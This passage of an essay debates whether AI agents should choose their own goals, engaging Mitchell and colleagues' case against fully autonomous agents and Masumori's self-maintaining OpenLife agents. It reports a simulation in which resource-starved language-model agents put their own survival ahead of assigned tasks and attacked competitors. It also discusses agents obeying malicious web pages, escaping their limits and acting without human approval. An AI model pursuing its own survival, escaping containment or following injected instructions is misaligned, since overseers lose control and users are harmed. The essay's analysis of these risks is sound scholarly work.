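A serious reply is that a system without norms of its own is only as safe as the people who instruct it. A human assistant who cares about honesty may refuse to file a fraudulent claim even if her employer insists. An agent that only carries out instructions has no such reason to refuse when its owner is dishonest or when a malicious web page instructs it in the owner's place. The Hugging Face incident also shows that agents can do serious harm while pursuing a goal someone else set.

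That reply refutes the idea that a system is safe because it sets no goals of its own, but it doesn't establish that self-set goals would make it safer. Developers can train a model to refuse fraudulent claims without letting it choose its own goals, and a system that could choose them might choose to help with fraud. An employer can accept a human assistant's independence partly because she shares most of her society's values and the law can hold her to account, neither of which is guaranteed for a machine.

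Mitchell and colleagues, who themselves worked at Hugging Face, raise a different objection, that the risks to people increase as users give up control. They reached this conclusion after working through a list of values, including privacy, security and truthfulness. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

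This definition doesn't depend on whether an agent sets its own goals. An agent that rewrites its own software could still work only on the refunds it was assigned, and one that chooses its own goals could be confined to a sealed computer. Someone could therefore accept everything Mitchell and colleagues recommend and still want to build a machine that chooses its own goals, provided it couldn't escape its limits.

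The claim by Mitchell and colleagues that full autonomy has no clear benefit is the easiest part of *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* to challenge. They acknowledge that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful and might produce solutions that people wouldn't foresee. Human control also has risks that the missile case leaves out. During a cyberattack on a hospital at night, an agent might need to write and run a repair before anybody could review it, and patients could die while it waited for approval. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that such an agent should have an off switch and work within limits that people set beforehand. That seems right, but it would make the agent semi-autonomous by their definition, even though nobody approved the repair. Their position is then more modest than the title suggests, because it allows much unsupervised action and rules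 out only systems that can override the limits people set.

Masumori and colleagues offer a more direct defence of self-maintaining agents. Their agents depend on budgets, websites, human oversight and one another, so they must work with all of these to keep running. They argue that such dependence could make autonomy stabilising, and they report that they haven't seen their agents seize resources or try to escape. They add that the deployment was contained and does not guarantee safety.

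An agent that depends on its owner's money has a reason to please her, but also a reason to stop her from cutting it off. Masumori and a colleague had earlier found in a simulation that language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and even attacked competitors. Whether an agent pleases its owner or resists her probably depends on whether it has any other way to survive, and the OpenLife agents had almost none.

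For most of the work people now give to agents, self-set goals would be a drawback even if they were safe. A passenger claiming for a cancelled flight wants an agent that notices when the airline offers a voucher, tells her if the claim looks doubtful, and perhaps suggests claiming for her other cancelled flights. An agent can do all of that with sub-goals and good judgement, and she wouldn't want it to abandon the claim for a goal of its own. Anyone building an agent that sets its own goals needs another reason, such as the wish to understand life by making something like it. That reason justifies a contained experiment much more easily than a product with access to her bank account.
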